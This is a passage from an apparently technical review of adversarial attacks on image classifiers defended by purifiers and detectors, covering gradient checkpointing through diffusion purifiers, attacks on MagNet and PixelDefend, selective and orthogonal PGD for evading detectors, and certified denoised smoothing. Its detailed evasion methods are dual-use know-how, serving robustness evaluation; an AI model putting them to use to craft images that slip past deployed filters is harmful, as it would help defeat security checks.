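Here n is a trained network that estimates the noise in the image, z is a fresh random draw, and αₜ, ᾱₜ and σₜ are constants fixed in advance for each step. Since n is a U-net with tens of layers, Kang and colleagues count thousands of layers in the whole chain.

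Standard backpropagation stores the internal values of every layer until it has used them, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Du and colleagues measured this on an energy-based purifier, which repeatedly nudges an image towards lower values of a learned "energy" and adds a little noise each time. The purifier uses 1,500 steps, but backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150, even with a single CIFAR-10 image.

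Early evaluators used approximations to work around the limit. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to compute the gradient. This method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In 2023, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* introduced an attack that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and backpropagates through this shorter chain, while the defender still runs the full one.

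Under PGD with averaging over random draws, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used the shorter chain. The same study tested SODEF, a defence that also solves a differential equation but uses no diffusion model. Without SODEF, the classifier was 53.69% accurate under attack. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, which are approximate, but accuracy fell to 49.28% under exact gradients, so the defence had made the classifier weaker.

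### Gradient checkpointing

An attacker can get the exact gradient with little memory by calculating parts of the chain twice. The method is known as gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards. Save the image after each step and the random noise used in that step, but discard the network's internal values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final purified image.
3. Load the image saved just before the last step, rerun that step with the same noise, and backpropagate through it alone.
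4. Discard the internal values again and move one step back, until the gradient reaches the attacker's image.

The saved images take up little memory, about 1.2 megabytes for a hundred CIFAR-10 images at four bytes per value. In Du and colleagues' test, memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, and the attack took about twice as long as standard backpropagation where both could run. Their checkpointed gradients matched exact gradients to within about one part in a million.

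Checkpointing solves the memory problem but would not help if the gradient had vanished. The energy-based purifier is a hard test for vanishing gradients because its chain is long. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients, so the gradient was still usable after 1,500 steps.

That result applies to a version that Du and colleagues retrained with smooth activation functions. The original network's energy is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the exact gradient carries no more information than BPDA's. An attacker of the original network would need another source of gradients, such as the smooth version.

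### DiffPure under successive attacks

Nie and colleagues first reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects results from several attacks at the same budget.

| Attack | How it gets the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as the identity | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
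| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | Shorter chain | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact, by checkpointing | 45.83% |

The exact attack used 200 steps with 20 random draws per step. Doubling the draws left accuracy at 45.64%, and doubling the steps left it at 46.16%, so the attack had roughly converged. A different loss or kind of perturbation might still lower accuracy further.

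BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was the weakest attack here. An evaluator who relied on it because of its success in 2018 would have overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 35 points.

### MEFA

MEFA, a 2026 framework by Du and colleagues, generates adversarial images and scores them in separate programs. The attack runs 100 steps of PGD, or of a version with adaptive step sizes, averages exact gradients over 20 random draws at each step, and saves the resulting images. A second program purifies each saved image 50 times and averages the classifier's logits over the 50 results. Because the images are saved, evaluators can change the scoring without repeating days of computation.

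They used 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 under the adaptive-step attack.

| Purifier | Clean images, 50 replicates | Under attack, one replicate | Under attack, 50 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| A DDPM purifier | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 85.69% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

More replicates can raise the score. Against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's score rose from 70.00% with one replicate to 77.65% with 50. Averaging over replicates helps on images that usually get the right label and hurts on the rest.

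On 60 images, three trials with one replicate gave accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 replicates, the range narrowed to 55.00%–58.33%. All of these accuracies are well above the result for 510 images. Replicates reduce the noise from the purifier's random draws, but not the noise from the choice of test images. With 510 images, the margin of error is about four points either way. For ImageNet, where DiffPure kept 22% accuracy with one classifier and 34% with another at 4/255, the margin is about eight or nine points.

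Du and colleagues also rescored DiffAttack, which adds a reconstruction loss to the classification loss. Its paper reported 46.88% for DiffPure, but fifty replicates of DiffAttack's saved images gave 61.57%, which is 18.82 points more than MEFA. According to Du and colleagues, DiffAttack's code for this purifier also computes gradients differently, using the adjoint method, whereas MEFA backpropagates exactly. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the loss and how much from the gradient method.

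### Errors in the gradient code

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) isolated the effect of DiffAttack's reconstruction loss by rerunning several attacks with the same corrected gradient code. They measured accuracy by majority vote over ten purifications for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under both DiffAttack and the standard attack, which has no reconstruction loss. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, it kept 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the standard attack. With corrected gradients, the reconstruction loss therefore did not help against DiffPure in either test, and on ImageNet it made the attack weaker.

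Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In one case, rounding in a widely used library made the recomputed step run at a slightly different noise level from the original. Other programs left out entire paths through which the input affects the output.

The missing gradient routes mattered most for guided purifiers, which pull the image back towards the input during denoising. This pull is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software omits unless the user requests them. In MimicDiffusion, the entire gradient with respect to the input depends on these second derivatives, because the purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues attacked it with the missing derivatives restored, a majority vote over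 128 purifications classified only 25.78% of images correctly.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) argues that averaging gradients over all the random draws can fail because different draws have different weaknesses and their gradients cancel. Its attack gives more weight to draws that seem to share a weakness. To save time, it computes a gradient at the purified image for every draw, combines these gradients, and sends the result back through a single representative chain. At 4/255, the attack got close to its best result on DiffPure in 26 steps, while PGD needed 125.

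With the corrected code, DiffHammer's advantage mostly disappeared. Under majority voting, it left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy, which differed from the standard attack's result by three images out of 256. On GDMP, a guided purifier, DiffHammer was weaker, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80% for the standard attack. The shortcut may still be useful to an attacker with little computing power.

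### Why some reported accuracies are much lower

Kassis and colleagues also report 17.19% for DiffPure, far below MEFA's 42.75%. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Under their stricter measure, they purify the image ten times at every step of the attack and count the attack as successful at the first wrong label. Over 100 steps, there are up to 1,000 chances for a wrong label, so an image that the system labels correctly 99.9% of the time would still have about a 63% chance of being mislabeled at least once.

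This measure is appropriate when the attacker can submit every intermediate image to the real system. It is too harsh on the defence if the attacker computes offline and submits only the finished image, because a wrong label on the attacker's copy of the system may not recur on the defender's. When Kassis and colleagues ran each finished image 20 times and required every label to be right, accuracy was 30.86%.

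Even without an attack, DiffPure can lead to a wrong label on some runs and a correct one on others. In the *DiffHammer* tests on clean CIFAR-10 images, it was right on 90.98% of individual runs, but it labelled only 76.56% of the images correctly on all ten runs.

Kassis and colleagues obtained the lowest accuracies by replacing the usual pixel-by-pixel changes with smooth ones that affect neighbouring pixels together. The purifier's noise is less likely to drown out these changes, which they limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, instead of a norm. With a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.73% or 3.13%, depending on the classifier. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight purifications, it was 0%. These results are not directly comparable with the 8/255 results, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than 8/255. They do show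 that DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 is a poor guide to its accuracy under other changes that people would barely notice.

### Whether a costly attack counts as protection

MEFA took about 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on DiffPure, and a full experiment took nine days. One could regard this long running time as part of the defence.

If two systems are equally robust but one takes ten times as long to attack, Athalye and colleagues do not count that one as more robust. They also consider it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing power artificially. Uesato and colleagues likewise call the amount of computation PixelDefend requires a form of obscurity.

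The way compute grows with the purifier's length also favours the attacker. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and checkpointing adds a second forward pass, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step takes roughly as much compute as 8,000 purifications. Making the purifier ten times as long multiplies the compute needed for both the attack and every ordinary image by ten. In cryptography, by contrast, one extra bit in a key can double the attacker's work while adding almost nothing to the defender's.

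Attacks can also become faster after a defence is in use. MEFA was both faster and more accurate than the adjoint attack, which took 23 minutes per image on the same hardware. The shorter-chain attack took about four minutes and left 50.59% accuracy. Meanwhile, the compute required limits honest evaluators to testing a few hundred images.

The computing time an attack takes is most useful as a defense when the attacker needs many images or has little time. At 18 minutes each, 10,000 adversarial images would occupy the same hardware for 125 days. Someone trying to get spam past a filter might give up, and someone attacking a live video feed could not wait. But 18 minutes would not stop someone who needs one forged document to pass one check. A defender who relies on attack time should therefore report the computing time per successful image, along with the hardware and the best known attack,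 and expect to revise the figure. Robust accuracy at a given budget should be treated as a separate claim, since it does not rise because an attack is slow.

Li and colleagues' tests suggest that diffusion purifiers may not need many denoising steps for robustness. With the DDIM version, which adds no noise during denoising, cutting the steps from 100 to one barely changed robust accuracy (41.21% to 41.41%), while clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.80%. The DDPM version did need more steps. Cutting them from 100 to five lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%, but clean accuracy fell even further, from 90.49% to 68.75%.

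## Whether the attacker faces a constrained multi-objective problem

Some designers argue that a purifier protects a classifier even against an attacker with exact gradients and plenty of computing time, because the attacker has to fool the classifier and defeat the purifier at once, and progress on one goal undoes progress on the other. This protection would be more durable than protection that comes from a purifier's length or randomness, because it would not depend on the attack being hard to compute. Whether the argument works depends on which mathematical problem the attacker has to solve.

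### Three kinds of problem

Constrained optimisation has one quantity to improve and one or more limits to respect. The end-to-end attack has this form:

maximise L( f(g(x′)), y ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The loss L ranks all the permitted images x′, and the attacker wants the one at the top.

A feasibility problem has limits but nothing to improve. Suppose a detector rejects an image when its score D(x′) exceeds a threshold τ, and let m(x′) be the system's margin for the true class, which is negative when the label is wrong. The attacker needs any image that satisfies

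m(x′) < 0, D(x′) ≤ τ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An image that barely passes the detector is as useful as one that passes easily.

An attacker who wants both the least visible perturbation and the largest margin for the wrong class has a multi-objective optimisation problem. Such a problem has two or more objectives and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front. Moving along the front improves one objective at the expense of another, so the attacker has to choose a point by preference.

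An ordinary attack on a classifier is a feasibility problem, since any wrong label within the perturbation budget is enough. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that PGD can solve this problem because the wrong label is the only complicated condition. The attacker makes that condition the objective and enforces the budget with a simple projection. A detector adds a second complicated condition, and PGD has no simple way to project an image onto the set of images that the detector accepts.

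### The case for conflicting goals

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) argued for a purifier that adjusts each image to lower a self-supervised loss S, which needs no class labels. S measures whether a network extracts similar features from differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image. Attacks on the classifier tend to raise S even though the attacker does not target it, and the purifier takes 40 gradient steps to lower it again.

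An attacker who keeps S low leaves the purifier little to correct. Mao and colleagues therefore described the informed attack as

maximise L( f(x′), y ) subject to S(x′) ≤ s

where s is a typical value for natural images. They then moved the constraint into the objective, which gives L( f(x′), y ) − λ · S(x′). The weight λ sets how much effort goes into keeping S low.

Mao and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 10 on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 50 attack steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Raising λ reduced the purifier's benefit but also weakened the attack on the classifier, which they called a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker. Accuracy was lowest at λ = 0, when the attack ignored the purifier.

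Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, took up the argument for a purifier that needs no training. ZeroPur first moves the image for ten steps so that the classifier's internal features become more like those of a blurred copy. It then takes 50 more steps in the direction this suggests. If the attacked image and its blurred copy already have matching features, the first stage has nothing to work with. The informed attack therefore maximises

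L( f(x′), y ) + λ · cos( e(x′), e(blur(x′)) )

where e gives the classifier's features and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point the same way. The team tried values of λ from 0 to 10,000 on two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 40 steps at 8/255. Again the best attack was at λ = 0, and they concluded that the attacker gains nothing by accounting for the purifier.

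Kalaria and colleagues described the same pair of goals for APuDAE, the loop that lowers an image's reconstruction error E. Their attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier and has an error as low as a clean image's, by adding a weighted error term to the classification loss:

L( f(x′), y ) + β · E(x′)

With a positive β, this formula would raise the error, but Kalaria and colleagues describe the attack as lowering it. They chose β separately for each dataset to make the attack as strong as possible. Most of the changes in the attacked images were along edges, where changes affect the autoencoder's error least.

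Their results do not fit the lose-lose picture, because accounting for the purifier's error made the attack stronger on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 50.7% under the combined loss, compared with 68.0% under the attack that approximated the loop with a single pass through the autoencoder. The corresponding figures were 85.7% and 89.1% on MNIST, and 40.7% and 53.6% on ImageNet.

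*AMRM-Pure* reports a much sharper conflict. Its purifier adjusts an image to make it easier for a masked autoencoder to reconstruct, and the attack minimises

(1 − α) · R(x′) − α · L(x′)

where R is the reconstruction loss and L the classification loss. At α = 0.1, R was only 0.04 but L was a feeble 0.19. At α = 0.9, L rose to 4.4 and R to 0.19. No setting gave both a low reconstruction loss and a strong attack, and the paper concludes that the two goals are inherently conflicting in this formulation.

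### Only the final label counts

The attacks on Mao and colleagues' purifier, on ZeroPur and on APuDAE all try to make f(x′) wrong, but the defended system outputs only f(g(x′)), the classifier's label for the purified image. The attacker succeeds if that label is wrong and the perturbation is within the budget, even if the classifier would have labeled the unpurified image correctly. So when the only defense is a purifier, the attacker has one objective, subject to the perturbation budget.

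An attacker can succeed by finding an image x′ that the classifier f misclassifies and the purifier g barely changes, since f(g(x′)) will then probably be wrong too. But other images would also work, and an attacker who requires both conditions excludes them. If the search fails, the cause may be these requirements, which the attack doesn't need.

In the earlier linear example, with the classifier score x₁ + 3·x₂ and the purifier (x₁ − 5·x₂, 0), the input (0.8, 0.2) fools the pair but meets neither requirement. The bare classifier classifies it correctly, with a score of 1.4 compared with 1 for the clean input, and the reconstruction error is large.

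Experiments on the complete systems support the same conclusion. Liu, Yang and colleagues also attacked ZeroPur with BPDA, using a single loss with no λ and the identity as the stand-in. With a normally trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 69.62% under AutoAttack and 39.48% under 40 steps of BPDA. With a WideResNet, it was 68.60% under AutoAttack and 34.42% under BPDA. Running the purifier inside the attack should not have helped this much if ignoring it were the attacker's best choice.

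Accuracy under BPDA stayed near 70% when the classifiers had been trained with much heavier image augmentation. But ZeroPur uses only the sign of the gradient at each step, so it has no useful derivative, and the identity is a crude substitute for one. A better substitute might lower all these figures. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks such as BPDA.

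*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) attacked Mao and colleagues' purifier and the classifier together, using BPDA with gradients averaged over 16 random draws. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the classifier alone under the same underlying attack, so the purifier made the classifier slightly less robust.

Mao and colleagues reported a gain from 60.22% to 67.79% for one classifier under AutoAttack, but only from 62.30% to 64.64% under 50 steps of PGD. AutoAttack looked weaker than PGD because it ran on the classifier alone and returned the original image when that image was already misclassified or when it found no adversarial perturbation. The purifier therefore received some unperturbed images.

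*AMRM-Pure* reports a similar comparison, in which the combined attack at α = 0.9 left the method's two main versions with 87.24% and 88.27% accuracy. An attack using the full gradient through the purifier left them with 50.57% and 62.13% on CIFAR-10. The objectives did conflict in the combined attack's formula, but an attacker with the full gradient has no reason to use that formula.

Mao and colleagues had a practical reason for using a combined loss. Attacking their purifier directly means maximising one loss while the purifier minimises another, and they expected this alternation to give unstable gradients. A combined loss can be a sensible tactic in that situation, as it was against APuDAE, where nobody had unrolled the purifier's loop. But it is still a search method with a weight chosen by the attacker, so even if the attack does poorly at every weight, that does not show that the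 purifier and classifier together are robust.

### Where a defence does add a constraint

The attacker's task changes when the system can reject an image, either because a detector flags it or because the classifier gives it different labels before and after purification. In the second case, the attacker must make f(x′) and f(g(x′)) the same wrong label.

Such a rule can help a great deal. In the linear example, the attacker would need

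x₁ + 3·x₂ < 0 and x₁ − 5·x₂ < 0

Adding five times the first score to three times the second gives 8·x₁ < 0, so x₁ must be negative. Since x₁ starts at 1, the attacker needs a budget above 1. The bare classifier fails at budgets above 1/4. The purifier on its own lowers that limit to 1/6, but using the two together with an agreement check raises it to 1. The check works here because the input that fools one component pushes the other towards the right answer. An attacker can still force a rejection with a budget just over 1/6, which matters if rejections are harmful.

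An image has thousands of values, so an attacker has many directions in which to look for a change that fools both the purifier and the classifier. MagNet's CIFAR-10 version compared the classifier's output probabilities for the raw and reconstructed images and rejected the image if they differed too much.

Sometimes an attack can evade the detectors without being designed to. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the undefended classifier to compute perturbations with small L1 and L2 norms. About 90% of the resulting images on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 passed MagNet's detectors and were still misclassified, compared with at most 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the strength its designers had reported, so the original may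 have done somewhat better.

The attacker also faces several conditions when one image has to fool several systems, for example every autoencoder that MagNet might randomly pick. If the image must fool all of them, the attacker has a feasibility problem. If the attacker only wants to fool as many as possible and counts each equally, the number fooled is a single objective. The attacker needs a Pareto front only if they value the systems separately and have not decided how to weigh them against each other.

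Having to fool more systems does not always create more conflict between the attacker's objectives. For instance, the perturbations that Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed on one diffusion purifier also fooled others. By contrast, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) optimises a camouflage texture to fool several object-detection networks in a driving simulator, and finds that the gradients for different networks conflict. Its method removes the conflicting components before each update.

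*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measures the effect of a consistency condition. Its detector runs an object detection model and a segmentation model on the same image and checks whether their outputs agree. The table gives each model's mean average precision, which measures how accurately it finds objects, and the consistency between the two models.

| Attack aimed at | Detection score | Segmentation score | Consistency |
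|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Wrong and consistent outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

When the attack also aimed for consistency, consistency rose from 0.34 to 0.52. This weakened the attack slightly, since the models became a little more accurate, but both were still almost useless. Whether 0.52 is enough to evade detection depends on the detector's threshold, and a stricter threshold would also reject more clean images.

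In principle, constraints could make an attack impossible. *KoALA* (2025) combines two detectors, one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other on the L0 norm, which counts changed values. It proves that, under its assumptions, no perturbation can meet the necessary conditions for evading both detectors, so even a better search would not find a successful attack. The proof applies to perturbations of the classifier's internal features and only where a certain inequality holds for the clean image, so its practical value depends on how many images satisfy that inequality.

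### How attackers got past MagNet and PixelCNN

Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet as a system with real constraints. Because their grey-box attack could not use the defender's weights, they trained 32 autoencoders of their own as stand-ins for both the detectors and the reformers. They then minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is the classifier loss, added up over all the surrogate reformers Rⱼ:

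ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( Z₋ₜ(Rⱼ(x′)) − Zₜ(Rⱼ(x′)), −1 )

Each term is the margin loss described earlier, and it stops falling once the target class leads by 1. This small lead makes it more likely that an image which fools the surrogates will also fool the defender's autoencoder. The third term is the detector loss:

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

The detector penalty is zero for every surrogate detector Dⱼ that accepts the image, so passing by a wider margin does not lower the attack's loss. Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds τⱼ to reject 1% of clean images, whereas MagNet's own thresholds rejected only 0.1%. An image that passed the stricter surrogates was therefore likely to pass the real detectors.

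Binary search set the weights c and d together. If they are too small, the distance term dominates and the image hardly changes. Each attack ran for 10,000 gradient steps. The table gives results for the first 1,000 test images, with a random wrong class as the target for each.

| Dataset | System | Success | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier alone | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
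| CIFAR-10 | Classifier alone | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the average change an attack needed by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. That gives some protection against an attacker who can make only small changes, but the detectors account for only part of it. The attack also had to work after the reformer processed the input, and to transfer to autoencoders that were not used to build it. Carlini and Wagner did not tune settings such as the number of surrogates, and they expected tuning to reduce the change needed.

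Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that rejects images to which PixelCNN, the network behind PixelDefend, assigns low probability. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of images from a PGD attack designed without regard to the detector, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They then added a weighted penalty for low PixelCNN probability to the attack's loss, and the detector caught 0% of the resulting images at the same perturbation limit and threshold.

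The new adversarial images were more probable, according to PixelCNN, than the natural images they came from. The attack had no cut-off at the threshold, so it kept making the images more probable long after this had stopped being useful. This did not make the attack fail, because the budget was large enough to meet both conditions. A weighted sum is less reliable when the budget is barely large enough to meet both.

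### Weighted sums and thresholded penalties

Suppose an attacker can change two values, by a and b, each by at most 0.45 in either direction. The classifier gives the wrong label if

2a + b > 1

and the detector accepts the input if a ≤ 0.3. The point (0.3, 0.45) meets both conditions, since 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05.

An attacker who uses a weighted sum maximises

2a + b − λa = (2 − λ)·a + b

The second value always goes to its limit, b = 0.45. If λ is below 2, the coefficient of a is positive, so a also goes to 0.45, where the classifier is wrong but the detector rejects the input. If λ is above 2, a goes to −0.45, where the detector accepts the input but 2a + b is −0.45, so the label is correct. At exactly λ = 2, a does not affect the sum, and the attack succeeds only if a starts between 0.275 and 0.3.

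An evaluator who tried many values of λ would find attacks that fool the classifier or pass the detector, but never both. The trade-off would look unavoidable, even though an attack that does both exists. The Pareto front for a high score and a low a is the straight line b = 0.45. As λ changes, the optimum of the weighted sum jumps from one end of this line to the other, but the attacker needs a point in a stretch near a = 0.3 that covers less than 3% of the line.

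Penalties that stop at the threshold do not have this problem. The attacker can minimise

c · max( 1.02 − (2a + b), 0 ) + d · max( a − 0.3, 0 )

where 1.02 leaves a small safety margin above 1. This loss is zero at (0.3, 0.45), and it can be zero only at points that meet both conditions. That is true for any positive weights c and d. The loss is also convex, meaning that it has no false valleys, so gradient descent with small enough steps will reach such a point. A neural network gives no such assurance, and there the weights affect which path the search takes.

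The detector still raises the budget the attacker needs by a fifth. Without it, the attack that needs the smallest budget moves both values equally, and 3ε > 1 requires a budget above 1/3. With it, a cannot exceed 0.3, so b, and therefore the budget, must be above 0.4. The detector gives complete protection against budgets between 1/3 and 0.4 but does not help against larger ones.

### Conflicting gradients

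Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for an attack that satisfies one condition by a wide margin while failing another. They point out that a good weight λ is hard to find because the attacker does not know the right range in advance. The right value can also change during the search, so a weight that suits the last steps can ruin the first ones.

The gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions. In the worked case, the direction that raises the classifier's error is (2, 1) and the direction that satisfies the detector is (−1, 0). Their cosine similarity is about −0.89 (−1 is exactly opposite), but some point still meets both conditions. Gradient conflict describes only local directions of improvement, so it does not show whether both conditions can be met.

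Their first remedy, selective PGD, works on one condition at a time. If the classifier still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, the attack takes a step on the classifier's loss. Once the classifier is fooled, the attack takes a step on the detector's score. In the worked case, with steps of 0.05 that use only the gradient's sign, the search goes like this:

1. Starting from (0, 0), both values rise together for seven steps to (0.35, 0.35). The classifier is now wrong, but the detector rejects the input.
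2. A detector step lowers a to 0.3, and the classifier becomes correct again.
3. The attack alternates between the two, and b gains 0.05 each time round, because only the classifier steps move it.
4. The twelfth step lands on (0.3, 0.45), which meets both conditions.

The second remedy, orthogonal PGD, tries to avoid undoing earlier progress. Before a step on the classifier's loss L, the attacker removes the part of its gradient that lies along the detector's gradient:

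∇L − ( ∇L · ∇D / ‖∇D‖² ) · ∇D

The result is perpendicular to ∇D, so a small step along it barely changes the detector's score. Steps on the detector use the same formula with L and D swapped.

This works well from (0.45, 0.45), where the classifier is already wrong. The corrected detector step is (−0.2, 0.4), which lowers a and would raise b enough to keep 2a + b constant. The budget prevents b from rising, so only a changes, and with small steps a drops below 0.3 before the classifier becomes correct again.

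The same method fails from (0, 0) because its orthogonal steps preserve a condition that the attacker had room to relax. The corrected classifier step is (0, 1), so b rises to its limit while a stays at zero, and the score never exceeds 0.45.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had broken before. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped detection. Perturbations were limited to 0.01 in L-infinity norm, about 2.6/255, and the detectors rejected 5% of clean images.

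| Detector | What it examines | Success first reported | Orthogonal PGD | Selective PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of patterns planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | The classifier's internal activity | At most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image | At most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
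| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | Not run |

At 8/255, every attack the team ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The third detector is a form of agreement check, so its failure is a reason not to rely on the linear example. The result for the fourth is less direct, because the team replaced that detector's original decision rule with a small neural network.

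Selective PGD did far better against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget, but orthogonal PGD did slightly better against Sensitivity Inconsistency. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying either method blindly, since a future defence may require another way to avoid waste. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector by repeatedly attacking it and the classifier together and teaching it to catch the results.

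Recent detector evaluations still rely on combined losses. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds two detector scores to the classification loss and tries a range of weights. *GraphRectify* (2026) runs four attacks, the longest with 100 steps, and each optimises one joint objective for misclassification and evasion. Trying several weights or optimisers strengthens such a test, but in the worked case every weight except one is certain to fail. Running selective PGD as well would show whether a detector's result reflects a conflict between misclassification and evasion or a badly balanced combined loss.

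## When a purifier's protection survives attacks built for it

Most purifiers lost nearly all their protection against attacks designed for them, but a few kept a useful amount. Some of these rely on training against strong attacks, some on reconstructions that look natural, and some on a mathematical proof. Only a proof gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how hard people have tried to break the system.

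### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing produces certificates, which prove that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label, in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of the image.
2. Run a denoiser on the noisy image.
3. Classify the result.
4. Repeat many times with fresh noise, and return the most frequent label.

The denoiser makes it possible to use an ordinary classifier, without retraining it on noisy images as Gao and colleagues had to.

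Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a single noisy run gives the top class, and suppose p is above 1/2. Then no perturbation can change the outcome of the vote if its L2 length is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64.

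The proof looks for the system that a perturbation δ would hurt most. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by δ. The most vulnerable system has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the top label on one side and another label on the other. Its probability of giving the top label falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The probability cannot fall further for any other system with the same p. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the probability at 0.61 or higher, so the top label still wins. At length 0.64, the probability could fall to one half, and the top label could lose the vote.

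This proof depends only on how often each label comes up, so it holds even if the denoiser contains rounding, a codebook or a long loop, and even if its gradients are useless.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 runs all give the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. The radius rises to 1.23 with 1,000 unanimous runs and to 1.91 with 100,000. *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds per image, so 100,000 runs would take 30 hours. Smoothing therefore needs a denoiser that works in very few steps.

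More noise does not always give a larger radius. At σ = 1, the system needs a p of only 0.74 to match the radius of 0.64 obtained at σ = 0.5, but the denoiser has to recover the picture from twice as much noise. If p drops to 0.7, the radius falls to 0.52.

Diffusion models are natural candidates for the denoiser because they learn to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. According to Liu and Wei, a team led by Carlini used them this way and obtained non-trivial certified robustness, and another team later improved on that result.

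The certificate has several limits:

- It covers L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 in L-infinity norm can have an L2 length of 1.74, far beyond 0.64. A radius of 0.64 covers every L-infinity perturbation only up to about 3/255. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it covers them only up to about 0.4/255.
- It shows that the label is stable, but the label may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the system labels correctly and whose radius is large enough.
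- It applies only to a vote over fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict.
- It does not cover larger changes that people would still accept, such as a small rotation or a sticker on a road sign.

A system may also resist perturbations larger than its certified radius, so its certified accuracy can be far below its accuracy under attack.

### An autoencoder trained against attacks on the whole system

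The guided denoiser learned from perturbations computed in advance on the classifier alone, and it failed when attackers optimised through the denoiser as well. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, computed new attacks on the autoencoder and classifier together throughout training. They left a pretrained classifier unchanged and adjusted only the autoencoder, to minimise the average of

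max over δ of L( f(g(x + δ)), y ) + λ · D( g(x), x )

The first term is the highest loss PGD can find within the budget. In the second, D measures how much the autoencoder changes a clean image, and λ is the term's weight. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to 0 for MNIST, where clean accuracy stayed high without the second term.

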